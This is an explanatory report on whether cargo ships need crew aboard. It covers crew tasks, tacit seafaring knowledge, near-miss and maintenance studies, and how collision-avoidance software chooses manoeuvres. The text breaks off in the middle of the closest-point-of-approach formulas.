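# Seafarers' roles and tacit knowledge in autonomous shipping, and whether ships need crew on board

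## What a ship's crew does, and what it means to move the work ashore or into software

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition comes from the voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. A MASS may therefore carry a full crew, a few people or nobody. The term usually refers to larger ships, which Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, distinguishes from the small uncrewed surface vessels that already survey seabeds and inspect pipelines.

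Whether a ship still needs people aboard depends on what those people do. A cargo ship's crew has two main departments. The deck department navigates the ship and looks after the cargo and the hull, and the engine department runs and repairs the machinery. Officers hold the higher certificates and take charge of watches (shifts of continuous duty), while ratings do most of the manual work. The master, or captain, commands everyone and is responsible for the ship.

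### One voyage

Two Dutch inventories of crew tasks together cover most of an ordinary trip. Van den Broek's *JIP Autonomous Shipping* (2019), written for the research organisation TNO, builds on a 2001 safety study and divides the deck crew's work on a bulk carrier into goals and sub-goals. In *Identification of a task-based implementation path for unmanned autonomous ships* (2021), Kooij and Hekkenberg started from a field study aboard the *Endurance*, a container ship sailing between two European ports, and checked their task list with seafarers and maritime academy teachers.

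Before the ship sails, a deck officer gathers the charterer's instructions, information about tides, currents and how the ship handles, and what the crew remember from earlier trips. The officer then proposes a route as a series of waypoints for the master to approve. Van den Broek regards this as strategic work that relies heavily on experience. Since nobody has to do it at sea, he suggests that people with nautical training write the plan in an office and upload it to the ship.

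To leave port, the crew work with many people from outside the ship. They deal with the port agent, the tugs, the linesmen who handle ropes on the quay, the traffic service ashore and the pilot, a local navigator who comes aboard to guide the ship out. Engineers start the engine and stand by it. Ratings at the bow and stern release the mooring lines, which is dangerous work. On the *Endurance*, three pairs did this while senior officers supervised. Arrival involves much the same steps in reverse.

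At sea, an officer keeps watch on the bridge while an autopilot steers. The officer looks out of the window, monitors the radar and the weather, talks to other ships and changes course when necessary. At night a second person helps with the look-out. Engineers maintain the machinery and repair what breaks, and Kooij and Hekkenberg point out that present propulsion systems rely on engineers being on board. Deck crew check refrigerated containers twice a day, tighten the lashings that hold the cargo and look after the hatch covers. On a bulk carrier they also ventilate the holds and take soundings, which measure the depth of liquid in tanks and holds. The ship also needs someone to cook and someone who can dress a wound.

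The crew stay busy in port, where they supervise loading, control who boards, take on fuel, hand over oil waste, show inspectors round and catch up on paperwork.

In emergencies, the crew fight fires, try to contain flooding, give first aid and pick up people from other vessels in distress. The two inventories cover little of this because they list ordinary operations. Under emergencies, van den Broek lists only preparing, holding and ending drills. Kooij and Hekkenberg include medical care and the upkeep of emergency equipment, but not firefighting. A planner who accounts for every item on both lists will still not have provided for fighting a fire.

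### How often each task comes up

Neither inventory ranks tasks by frequency, but most of them fall fairly easily into three groups.

| How often | Typical tasks | What could happen to them without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous under way | Look-out, following traffic, controlling heading and speed, monitoring the automatic systems and machinery | Sensors and software do the work while someone ashore supervises |
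| Occasional, from twice a day to once a voyage | Route planning, mooring, work with pilots and tugs, cargo checks, ballast, fuelling, routine maintenance | Planning moves ashore; a shore gang or port equipment moors the ship; maintenance waits for port |
| Rare | Repairing a breakdown at sea, fire, flooding, serious injury, rescue of others | Spare systems and fixed equipment must cope, because nobody can go and look |

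Some work is no longer needed once the crew is gone. A ship without a crew needs no cook, sewage treatment or muster of the watch. Van den Broek also puts all of "anticipate emergency" in this category. That seems right for lifeboat drills but wrong for much else, since cargo can burn with nobody aboard. He says somebody or something on the ship must still handle ballast, maintenance and seaworthiness, and suggests dividing the hull into compartments as one protection against damage.

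The groups also matter for crew size. An owner has to carry enough people for the busiest phase of the voyage, which on a short-sea container ship is loading and unloading. *Towards unmanned cargo-ships* took all navigation tasks away from such a crew and recalculated how many people the remaining work required. The number fell by three for normal sailing and by one for arrival and departure, but the owner could not reduce the crew unless the work in port changed as well.

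### Situational awareness

The purpose of all the continuous tasks is to know what is going on. Mica Endsley introduced the term situation awareness in 1988 for a pilot's internal model of the surrounding world, and later divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. IMO uses the same three levels and includes the condition of the ship's own systems among the things to perceive.

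A crossing at sea shows how the levels build on each other. Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship, 4 nautical miles ahead and 4 miles to the right, is heading west at the same speed. At the first level the officer sees an echo on the radar, 5.7 miles off, and perhaps a light. At the second, the officer notices that the compass bearing stays at 45 degrees while the distance shrinks, which means a risk of collision. At the third comes the forecast. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity, the two ships are closest after a time

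t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

Here **r** is (4, 4) and **v** is (−12, −12), so t is 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The closest point of approach, the smallest distance between the ships if neither changes course or speed, is zero.

Computers do this calculation easily. Van den Broek's breakdown of collision avoidance also includes "determine intention of vessels", which he divides into communicating, checking behaviour and using knowledge. Determining intention is harder to program, partly because some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that seafarers have it but can't write it all down. Other ships also react. Turning away from one ship may mean turning towards another, whose officer then responds, and the assessment has to start again.

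Researchers disagree about where this awareness lies. Endsley's critics argue that it belongs to the whole bridge, meaning the radar, the look-out, the officer and the talk between them, rather than being simply a picture in one person's head. Van den Broek largely accepts this. If he is right, a designer who replaces the look-out with cameras still has to make them work with the rest of the bridge.

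### Automation, remote operation and autonomy

Automation is equipment that does a set job in a set environment, such as an autopilot holding a heading. IMO states that better automation does not turn a ship into a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). A ship becomes a MASS when remote or autonomous technology supplements or replaces functions that the onboard crew would otherwise perform. Remote operation means that a person outside the ship operates the function. Autonomous operation means that the equipment determines what to do, under specified conditions, without human intervention.

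Van den Broek separates the range of conditions a ship can handle from the range it has authority to handle alone. If its authority is wider than its ability, the ship will act alone in situations it can't handle. Its ability also changes with its surroundings, so the same ship with the same software may manage well in mid-Atlantic and badly among islands. For this reason he thinks it meaningless to give a ship an autonomy level without describing the waters and traffic its designers had in mind. A third kind of independence, choosing one's own goals, is hardly relevant because nobody expects a ship to decide which cargo to fetch and at what price.

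A remote operator runs some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre (ROC) away from the ship. The job could be broad. *Competences for MASS ROC Operators*, a study from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), covers voyage planning, cargo operations, navigation, engineering and emergencies.

The operational envelope describes what a ship can and cannot do: where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, with what data connection, and how people and systems divide the work. A fallback state is a predefined state that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within the envelope. For example, a small container ship might shuttle across a fjord with nobody aboard, watched from a ROC. Its envelope covers that one route, winds up to a stated limit and a working data link. If one of its two radars fails, the ship carries on with the other in what IMO calls a degraded state,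 still inside the envelope. If the data link then drops, the ship is outside the envelope and enters its fallback state. It slows down, leaves the fairway and holds its position at a waiting place chosen in advance until the operator regains contact.

IMO applies all this to each function separately, and the mode may change during a voyage. One ship can therefore navigate autonomously while an engineer on board repairs a pump. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a plan of this kind for an ore carrier of about 325,000 tonnes. The bridge would be unmanned only under defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. The project is still a concept study, so the idea is unproven. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, most of the recent AI navigation projects only assist the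 officers on the bridge.

### How crews shrank, and why owners want to go further

Owners were cutting crews long before anyone planned an autonomous ship. Alarms and remote controls let engineers leave the engine room unattended for part of the day, with one of them on call. Autopilots and radar made it practical for one officer to keep a daytime bridge watch alone in good conditions. Offices ashore took over maintenance planning and some of the administration. Søren Skou, then chief executive of Maersk, said in 2018 that crews on its container ships had halved in two decades, which he credited to technology. Van den Broek, who quotes him, notes that smaller crews were mostly a by-product of technology designed mainly to support the people on board.

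The next crew cuts are harder to make profitable. Removing one more person benefits the owner only if the wages saved exceed the cost of the replacement equipment, and van den Broek expects that cost to rise steeply as the last crew members are replaced. He suggests, as a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, that replacing the last 20 per cent of the crew would take 80 per cent of the development money. More detailed work points the same way. *Towards unmanned cargo ships*, a doctoral thesis by Kooij (2021), sorted 41 crew tasks into 11 clusters, considered all 2,048 combinations of clusters kept and replaced, and selected six designs as steps towards an unmanned ship. Four of the six cost less than the conventional ship, and the engineers were the last crew members to be removed.

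The savings depend on the trade. The two alternating crews of the *Endurance* together cost €97,800 a month, so there is money to save. Kooij found smaller savings for ships that call at many ports, because they need more people ashore, and perhaps none for owners who pay their crews low wages but face high prices on land. Wages are a small part of the total cost of the largest container ships, so van den Broek does not expect those ships to be the first to become autonomous.

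Owners have reasons other than cost to automate ships or move work ashore, and the one they can quantify is a shortage of officers. BIMCO and ICS's *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), from two international shipping associations, puts the gap at 39,100 officers, about 3.6 per cent of the number the world fleet requires. BIMCO (2026) forecasts that the fleet will need another 113,735 officers by 2030. Ratings, however, are in surplus by 56,890, so the officer shortage gives owners no reason to automate ratings' work, such as handling ropes. IMO expects remote operators to have qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers, so moving officers' work ashore eases the shortage only if each operator can look after several ships or if shore work attracts people who would never have gone to sea.

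*Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, 2026) reports the case that researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF Ocean make for moving work ashore: one shore team can serve several ships, the hours suit family life, and people who use wheelchairs can do the jobs. A ship without cabins can also be smaller and burn less fuel. The uncrewed survey vessel *Reach Remote 1*, 24 metres long, emits 90 per cent less than the large offshore ships it replaces. Krogness acknowledges that a cargo ship cannot shrink like that, because the cargo still takes up the room.

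The simplest of the motives is crew safety, since people who work ashore are not at risk of drowning at sea. Haagensen (2026) makes this point for Ocean Infinity, which runs uncrewed and lightly crewed survey vessels, in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*. Haagensen has a business to promote, but acknowledges that immediate repair by hand is not always possible, so engineers must design the recovery from a failure in advance. Van den Broek considers it unproven that the ship itself also becomes safer.

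### Three questions

Whether ships still need a crew is really three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether a ship needs a human at all. Most people who design and regulate autonomous ships would say yes, for now. IMO wants a human master responsible for every MASS, and van den Broek argues that even fully autonomous systems sometimes fail and that somebody must step in when they do.

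Opinions differ on whether that human has to be on board, because the answer depends on what a person can notice and do from a control room, and on how long a ship can operate on its own when the link is down.

*Analyzing the Feasibility of an Unmanned Cargo Ship for Different Operational Phases* gives navigation, propulsion, communication, cargo handling and mooring separate traffic-light ratings for each phase of the voyage. It treats a ship as able to sail unmanned only if every task is feasible in every phase. But a task that fails in one phase does not always justify a crew for the whole voyage. A ship might need nobody for a week of open ocean and then six people for half an hour at the quay, who could come aboard from the shore.

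## What seafarers know that is not written down: theory and field studies

An inventory of crew tasks records what people do on a ship, but rarely how they do it. For example, Van den Broek lists using knowledge to judge other ships' intentions, but does not elaborate. If nobody has written that knowledge down, a designer who works from the inventory will leave it out of the software without noticing. How much that matters depends on why the knowledge is unwritten. Nobody has bothered to write some of it down, and some may be impossible to put into words.

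### Polanyi on skill

Much of the writing on tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example that he knows how to ride a bicycle but can't tell anyone how he keeps his balance. He may have no idea how he does it, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride just as well.

His explanation is that a skilled person attends to the performance as a whole while relying on many details they are aware of but do not attend to. A rower feels the blade of the oar moving through the water, although the handle is what presses on their palms. An officer bringing a ship alongside presumably does something similar, watching the gap between hull and quay while relying on the vibration of the deck and the pitch of the engine to judge whether the gap is closing too fast.

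An instructor can explain the separate movements of a skill, but Polanyi thought the pupil still has to discover the knack of combining them, which the instructor hasn't managed to put into words. He gave the example of medical students, who read about symptoms in textbooks but learn to recognise a disease at the bedside.

What people can put into words doesn't settle what a machine can do. Polanyi accepted that researchers might find out how cyclists balance. Engineers also don't have to copy the person. An autopilot compares the compass with the set course and moves the rudder, and engineers could build one without capturing a helmsman's feel for the wheel.

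### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. He had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him that his paper was about tacit knowledge. He later argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that the term covers three very different things, which he calls relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

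Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, that there is no deep reason for this. Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know. Suppose an engineer has learned that one cooling pump trips if it starts with its outlet valve fully open, and so always half-closes the valve first. The manual doesn't mention this, and although the engineer would happily explain it, a newcomer wouldn't know to ask. Programmers could encode this kind of knowledge piece by piece, but an owner who wants to do without the engineer has to find the pieces first.

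Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe. On a ship it includes easing the wheel before the bow swings too far, or feeling through the legs that the hull has become sluggish in shallow water. Collins thinks that people could in principle make this kind explicit too, because the obstacle lies in human bodies and reaction times. He gives the example of riding a bicycle on the Moon, where the rider would fall slowly enough to follow written instructions for balancing. A computer that reads its sensors many times a second similarly has time to follow explicit instructions for handling a ship.

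Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people count as a good loaf. At sea, officers share a sense of how closely ships may pass in a particular strait before somebody becomes alarmed, and of when a radio call helps or confuses matters. The collision regulations leave room for such customs and mention "the ordinary practice of seamen". Collins believes that, as far as we can foresee, nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit by small steps from what we know now, but he doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

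Most real tasks combine all three kinds of tacit knowledge. An officer mooring in a crosswind needs to know that this ship's bow thruster responds late (relational), to feel the ship start to drift (somatic), and to judge how hard a landing the people on this quay will accept (collective). Software might handle the first two parts well and still land the ship harder than those people will accept.

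### Learning from examples

The argument so far assumes that somebody has to state a rule before a computer can follow it. Machine learning removes that step. Engineers train a neural network on many examples, adjusting it until its outputs fit them. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued in Communications of the ACM in 2021 that AI had moved from tasks people have explicit knowledge of to tasks they have only tacit knowledge of. Recognising a face was one of Polanyi's favourite examples of a skill nobody can explain, and computers now do it routinely.

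Driving is the closest comparison with ships. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody can lay out as instructions. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, revisits this claim together with a similar one by Collins. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so Dreyfus was wrong about cars, but this doesn't refute Polanyi's account of how people know things. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, thinks neural networks strongly support that account and also model how bodies acquire habits. He still distinguishes living bodies from mechanical systems, but a shipowner could accept this distinction and still install autonomous navigation software.

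The objection is strongest for somatic knowledge. A network can learn from recorded voyages how a hull responds to wind, rudder and shallow water, if the sensors measured the right things and the recordings cover the conditions the ship will meet. According to Kambhampati's history, machine perception advanced rapidly only after the internet had made labelled examples plentiful. Shipping has many recordings of quiet ocean passages, but far fewer of a loaded tanker losing its steering in a narrow channel.

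Machine learning helps less with relational knowledge. A neural network might learn the engineer's trick with the valve if it shows up in the machinery log. If it doesn't, somebody still has to ask the engineer. Asking is also cheaper than using machine learning.

It is hardest to judge whether machines can acquire collective knowledge. Ships broadcast their positions, so a neural network can learn from thousands of encounters in a strait how closely ships there usually pass. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, concedes that systems of this sort could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, although he complains that ChatGPT produced fabrications as fluently as facts. But officers' customs are mostly not on the internet. A traffic recording shows what each ship did but not what its officer expected the other ship to do.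 And if a new wind farm narrows the fairway and local ships change their habits, the network needs new recordings, whereas an officer may hear about the change from a pilot the same day.

### Knowledge spread over a team

To study knowledge in use, the American anthropologist Edwin Hutchins observed and recorded navigation teams on US Navy ships in the 1980s, mainly on a helicopter carrier that he calls the *Palau* in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). The team could not rely on satellite positioning, so near land it worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the bridge, sighted landmarks and reported the bearings by telephone. A third wrote the bearings down, and a fourth drew them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position.

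No one person in this arrangement did the whole calculation, and much of the knowledge was in the equipment. Surveyors had already drawn the coast on the chart, for instance, so the plotter needed only a ruler and a pencil to use it. The sailors could also hear one another on the telephone line, which helped them catch mistakes and allowed beginners to learn the next job before they had to do it.

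On one approach to harbour the ship lost power and the team lost its gyrocompass. The sailors could now measure a landmark's direction only relative to the bow, and the team had to convert each sighting by hand:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Deviation is the compass error that the ship's own steel causes, and variation is the difference between magnetic and true north. With a compass heading of 40 degrees, a deviation of 2, a variation of 14 and a landmark 70 degrees to the right of the bow, the landmark's true bearing is the sum, 126 degrees. The first three numbers are the same for every landmark sighted at that moment, so it saves work if one person adds them up once and another adds the relative bearings. After several dozen sightings, the team had drifted into roughly this division of labour. Hutchins found that nobody had planned it, and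 that the team was working this way before any member could have described the method.

An interviewer who questioned those sailors one by one would have missed it. Collins's collective knowledge belongs to a whole society or profession, but here a handful of people developed their own in at most an hour or so of trouble. The *Palau*'s methods are obsolete on merchant ships, which plot their positions automatically and often have one officer on the bridge. A ROC will still need some equivalent of the shared telephone line so that people notice each other's errors.

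### Ship sense and harmony

Research at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg is closer to merchant practice. In *Ship sense*, Prison, Lützhöft and Porathe (2009) used the title phrase for the craftsmanlike side of handling a ship, which seafarers care about but very few can put into words. Active mariners who answered their questionnaire thought experience and training did most to develop ship sense. They rated what the body feels, such as acceleration and balance, almost as important as what the eyes see.

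*Ship sense* (Prison, 2013), a thesis that draws on three studies, gives more weight to sight and finds that the view outside the ship is the dominant source of information. The two results are compatible, since a mariner may get most information from the window and still hate to lose the feel of the deck. But they suggest different priorities for a ROC, which can show camera images far more easily than it can reproduce the ship's motion.

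The Chalmers researchers also interviewed eight master mariners, who described their main task as keeping the ship in harmony with its surroundings. The idea draws on research on car drivers and compares what a situation demands with what the person can handle. Wind, current, traffic and the ship's inertia increase the demand. Knowledge, experience and a good sense of space increase what the ship handler can cope with. The handler can also reduce the demand, usually by slowing the ship.

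In a canal, for example, when a ship passes close to the bank, the water speeds up in the gap and its pressure falls, which draws the stern towards the bank. A handler who feels this starting can reduce speed or correct the turn before the ship sheers across the channel. Correcting it later is harder because there is less room. Harmony is a loose concept, and the interviews give no way of measuring it, but it explains why early cues are useful. The masters divided a voyage into three phases that require different amounts of effort, so the value of ship sense probably varies considerably between open sea and harbour.

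Man, Lundh and Porathe (2021), in *Seeking Harmony in Shore-based Unmanned Ship Handling*, asked what happens to this unwritten knowledge when the ship handler moves ashore. They held a two-hour group discussion with ten master mariner students. The students had spent between 9 and 33 months at sea but had never served as officers. They first listed what they do to handle a ship from the bridge, then what they would do from a control centre. They mentioned radar and other screens, but talked most about feelings, and said that the "body reacted quicker than the instruments". They also said that feeling the ship kept them calm.

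*Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance* (Eriksen, 2021), a Danish doctoral thesis mainly about machinery, adds the behaviour of other ships to the list. Radar and electronic charts can sound an alarm when something comes too close, but Eriksen reports that crews generally ignore these alarms or switch them off in confined waters, where ships always pass close to things. Crews judge danger from many signs at once, including what they expect other vessels to do next.

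| Cue | What it may tell the crew | What might replace it ashore |
|---|---|---|
| View from the window, including wave patterns | Weather, wind, speed, distance | Cameras |
| Rolling, pitching, heaving and the sense of balance | How the ship is taking the sea and carrying its load | Motion sensors, shown on a screen |
| Vibration | Engine load, shallow water, a change of course | Vibration sensors |
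| Sound of wind, engine and waves slamming the hull | Rising weather, strain on the hull, a faulty machine | Microphones |
| Smell | Overheating, leaking fuel, fire | Smoke and gas detectors, in part |
| How readily the ship turns | Loading, suction from a bank | Rate-of-turn indicator |
| Behaviour of other ships | What their officers intend | Cameras, radar and radio, with somebody or something to interpret them |

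Most of the cues have some electronic substitute, but nearly all the substitutes appear on a screen, which the students saw as a problem. A person on the bridge can feel a roll while looking at something else, whereas a remote operator has to read it along with everything else. The students expected to be overloaded with information and unable to tell what mattered. They also worried that someone who isn't at risk would become too relaxed. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Thomas Porathe, who worked on several of these studies, warns that operators who seldom need to intervene may gradually lose their ship sense altogether.

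### How pilots learn

Maritime pilots are a good group for studying tacit knowledge because an organisation has to pass on their skill deliberately. They know in detail the depths, tides and obstacles of waters that a ship's own officers may never have seen. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Eklund (2024) studied how the Swedish Maritime Administration trains pilots.

Trainee pilots are usually experienced masters. Their training takes about a year. It starts with an introductory course of one to three months, followed by six weeks of basic training that includes simulators and practice in miniature ships. They then spend 6 to 12 months in the waters where they will work, and carry out 50 to 150 real pilotages under supervision before the final examination.

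Eklund reviewed 22 studies from safety-critical occupations and conducted two studies of the training. One examined how the teaching worked, with 21 participants. The other tried out eye-tracking, which records where a person is looking, as a teaching aid in the simulator, and included an evaluation of tacit knowledge with 57 participants. His data came from interviews, observation, questionnaires, documents and eye-tracking.

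He found that tacit knowledge passed only partly from one person to another, mainly during the apprenticeship on real ships and less in the simulator sessions. This is roughly what Polanyi would have predicted, although the simulator also had a different purpose, which was to let trainees practise rare and dangerous situations that no instructor would set up with a real tanker.

Eklund also had trouble defining what was being passed on. People in the training used the terms "intuition", "pattern recognition", "procedural knowledge" and "muscle memory" interchangeably. He eventually treated tacit knowledge as a framework of related components and compared it with eleven neighbouring concepts, from reflexes to cultural norms. This makes his finding about the simulator harder to interpret, because a component that nobody can define clearly is easy to miss. He recommends mentors, job rotation,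 continued contact with former staff, and a written collection of best practice and operational experience. The written collection would capture a lot of relational knowledge, and mentoring is meant for the rest.

The Swedish scheme depends on recruiting people who have already commanded ships. If owners take officers off ships, fewer people will start pilot training with that experience, and the simulator sessions will have to teach more of what trainees now learn in command. Eklund's results give some reason to doubt that the sessions could do this, at least in their present form.

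### What engineers catch, repair and cause

Eriksen's evidence about machinery depends less on what seafarers believe about their own skill. He studied near misses, events that could have ended in loss but didn't. One cargo company gave him 7,205 reports from 28 ships, covering almost 127 ship-years between 2012 and 2019. He kept the 481 reports of events that could plausibly have led to a serious accident, and sorted them into fire, flooding and contact, which includes collisions and groundings.

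| Near misses | Fire | Flooding | Contact | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 481 | 40% | 36% | 24% | 100% |
| Discovered by a person on board | 94% | 77% | 91% | 87% |
| Caused by human error | 45% | 29% | 42% | 38% |
| Caused by equipment failure | 55% | 69% | 14% | 50% |
| Harder to stop on an unmanned ship | 49% | 43% | 1% | 33% |
| Possible to contain there, but not to repair | 49% | 56% | 3% | 39% |

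The crew's main contribution was to notice problems early. A fuel leak near a hot exhaust pipe can start a fire, but the existing detectors react only to smoke, flame or heat. Somebody walking past can see or smell the leak before it ignites. The advantage is smaller with flooding, since a leaking pipe will eventually set off the alarm at the bottom of the hull. Eriksen stresses that alarms would have caught many of these events, but later, leaving less time to act.

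The same crews caused more than a third of the near misses. They left equipment unattended, stored oily rags badly, left watertight openings open, and made maintenance mistakes that let water into the wrong places. In 65 cases, a third of all the fire reports, the danger came from things like toasters, tumble dryers and cookers. Without a crew on board, those 65 cases would not occur, but most of the maintenance mistakes still would, because somebody would have to do the maintenance in a hurry while the ship is in port.

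Several of Eriksen's choices affect these figures. He was an engineer who knew one of the ships, and he used his own judgement to decide whether an unmanned ship could have stopped each event. He assumed that people would board the unmanned ship or control it remotely near port, where 92 per cent of the contact events happened, which is why contact looks almost unaffected. He also assumed that it would have today's machinery plus remote controls, so it could hardly do better than a crewed one. The figure of 87 per cent therefore describes ships whose designers expected people on board to notice problems. Designers of an unmanned ship would fit more sensors, though Eriksen warns that the extra equipment would bring its own failures. Reporting probably affects the figures too, since crews are likely to report a broken valve more readily than their own carelessness.

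Once something has broken, the difference between a crewed and an unmanned ship is plainer, because on an unmanned ship it stays broken until port. The usual answer is to carry spares that start automatically. Suppose a pump has a small chance λ of failing on any day, and a second pump takes over when it does. If nobody can repair the first, the chance of losing both on a voyage of T days is about

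(λT)² / 2

This gives 98λ² for one 14-day voyage and 7λ² for 14 one-day voyages with repairs in between. The long voyage is therefore 14 times as risky as the 14 short ones combined, although the pumps run for the same total time. Eriksen's more detailed calculation gives almost the same result. With a crew aboard, an engineer repairs the first pump to fail, so the length of the voyage hardly affects the risk.

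A third pump almost removes this risk. If λ is one in a thousand, the chance of losing two pumps in 14 days is about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of losing three is about 1 in 2 million. But some failures disable every pump at once, for example when debris blocks a shared water inlet. If 1 per cent of failures are of this kind, as Eriksen assumed, the chance of losing every pump in 14 days is about 1 in 7,000, and adding more pumps does not reduce it. Somebody on board might clear the inlet, but it is hard to see how to do that from shore. Eriksen considers this limit on spares a very serious obstacle to unmanned ships.

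Engineers' repairs are also easy for planners to overlook. Eriksen tested a standard planning method, reliability-centred maintenance, on a ship's cooling system. Planners use it to work out how each part can fail and what maintenance would prevent it, but it has no systematic way of showing how much depends on somebody fixing things after they fail. Engineers had taken it for granted that somebody would be there to do so. This is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, because anyone could have written it down but nobody thought it needed saying. Eriksen amended the method to include these repairs and applied it to a crewed and an unmanned ship. The preventive jobs were much the same for both, but every unit he analysed needed some extra backup on the unmanned ship. Design changes made the unmanned ship's risk acceptable, but never lower than the crewed ship's.

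Routine maintenance is also substantial. Eriksen analysed 26,433 maintenance jobs from five gas tankers and found that each ship needed about 14,300 hours of maintenance a year, enough for roughly eight full-time workers. A ship that never carries people at sea has no cabins or lifeboats to maintain, which saves 18 per cent of the work, but it needs a second main engine and steering gear, which adds 14 per cent. All the work would have to be done in port, where the ships spent 14 per cent of their time. Eriksen estimates that this would take almost 11 people working round the clock at every call. This workload helps to explain why Kooij's cost model removed the engineers last.

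Eriksen also used another set of company records, covering 29 ships, to check how often crews stop a ship from earning money. The records list every period when a ship was out of service and the customer didn't have to pay. Periods with causes that may have involved the crew took up 0.2 per cent of the ships' operating time. Random breakdowns and planned maintenance accounted for most of the remaining time out of service. An owner who removes the crew to reduce interruptions therefore has very little to gain.

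### The limits of asking and watching

Nearly everything known about ship sense comes from what seafarers tell researchers. Such accounts need care because, as Polanyi pointed out, people can learn to use a cue without knowing what it is. He described an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked which ones they were, they picked the wrong ones.

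Something similar may happen on ships. In *Perception of vibration*, a Dutch study, a contractor measured a vessel's vibration while researchers asked the crew how much they felt. In eight weeks of records, the measured vibration varied mainly with the engine setting and the ship's draught, while the vibration the crew reported varied with the strength of the wind. These are correlations from a single vessel, but an engineer who installed vibration sensors because the crew said they felt vibration might measure something other than what the crew were responding to.

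Interviews may also fail to show which kind of tacit knowledge a seafarer has, because, as Collins observes, all three kinds feel the same to the person who has them. A captain who insists that a skill cannot be taught may be right, or the skill may consist of teachable facts that nobody ever asked about. The people in these studies also have something at stake. Man and colleagues thought their students might have seen the unmanned ship as a threat to their careers, which might partly explain why the discussion at one point strayed into arguing that the whole idea was unworkable.

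Watching people at work only partly avoids this problem. An eye-tracker can show that a pilot looked at the water ahead of the bow, but not whether the pilot was reading the current. Asking for a running commentary could disrupt the skill being studied, because Polanyi held that people perform a skill less smoothly when they concentrate on its parts.

Even an accurate list of cues wouldn't show which ones a ship handler needs. Prison found that the view outside dominates, yet officers take ships through fog using radar and electronic charts, though perhaps more slowly or with a smaller safety margin. Conversely, a handler may depend heavily on a slight movement that no one has mentioned in an interview. To find out, a researcher has to remove the cue and see whether the handling gets worse, as simulator experiments with remote operators try to do.

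## Tests of how far seamanship can be encoded in navigation software

Navigation software must set a course and speed every second or so, even in situations where nobody has managed to put a seafarer's judgement into words. Developers fill those gaps with numbers they choose or a neural network they train. Researchers can then run the software through thousands of encounters and count the collisions, which tests seamanship without relying on what seafarers can describe.

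### From the sensors to the rudder

An autonomous navigation system starts by sensing the ship's surroundings. Radar measures the distance and bearing of objects that reflect its pulses, even at night and in fog. Most large ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Cameras help detect small boats that carry no AIS and reflect radar poorly. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) also lists laser scanners, microphones and weather instruments.

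The software then works out which signals come from the same ship. A radar echo 4.0 miles away and an AIS report 4.1 miles away on almost the same bearing are probably one vessel, so the software combines them into a track, a running estimate of the vessel's position and velocity. Even correct tracks can be misleading. A tug and the barge it is towing are two vessels, but no ship should steer between them because a towline connects them.

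The software then predicts where other ships will go. Most systems extend each ship's track in a straight line, on the assumption that the ship will hold its course and speed. The software uses this prediction to classify the encounter as crossing, head-on or overtaking, because a ship's duties under the 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs) depend on the type of encounter.

*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called velocity obstacles to choose a manoeuvre. The program marks every combination of course and speed that would lead to a collision if the other ship kept its course and speed. It enlarges these forbidden areas to allow for errors in the measured position and velocity, and also rules out turns to the wrong side under the COLREGs. It then picks the remaining velocity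 closest to the ship's intended one. It represents shallow water as clusters of circles, which it treats like a group of stationary ships. If no velocity remains, the ship slows to a stop, which can be unsafe because a loaded tanker may need a mile or more to stop and then lies in other ships' way.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes another common method, in which the software simulates a limited set of course and speed changes and scores each for collision risk, rule-breaking and effort. With either method, a controller then converts the chosen course into rudder and engine commands, allowing for how slowly the hull responds, and the cycle starts again.

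### The arithmetic of a crossing

Most of these programs judge risk by the time until the ships are closest, which follows as before from the relative position **r** and relative velocity **v**, and by the distance between them at that moment:

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

d = |**r** + **v**t|

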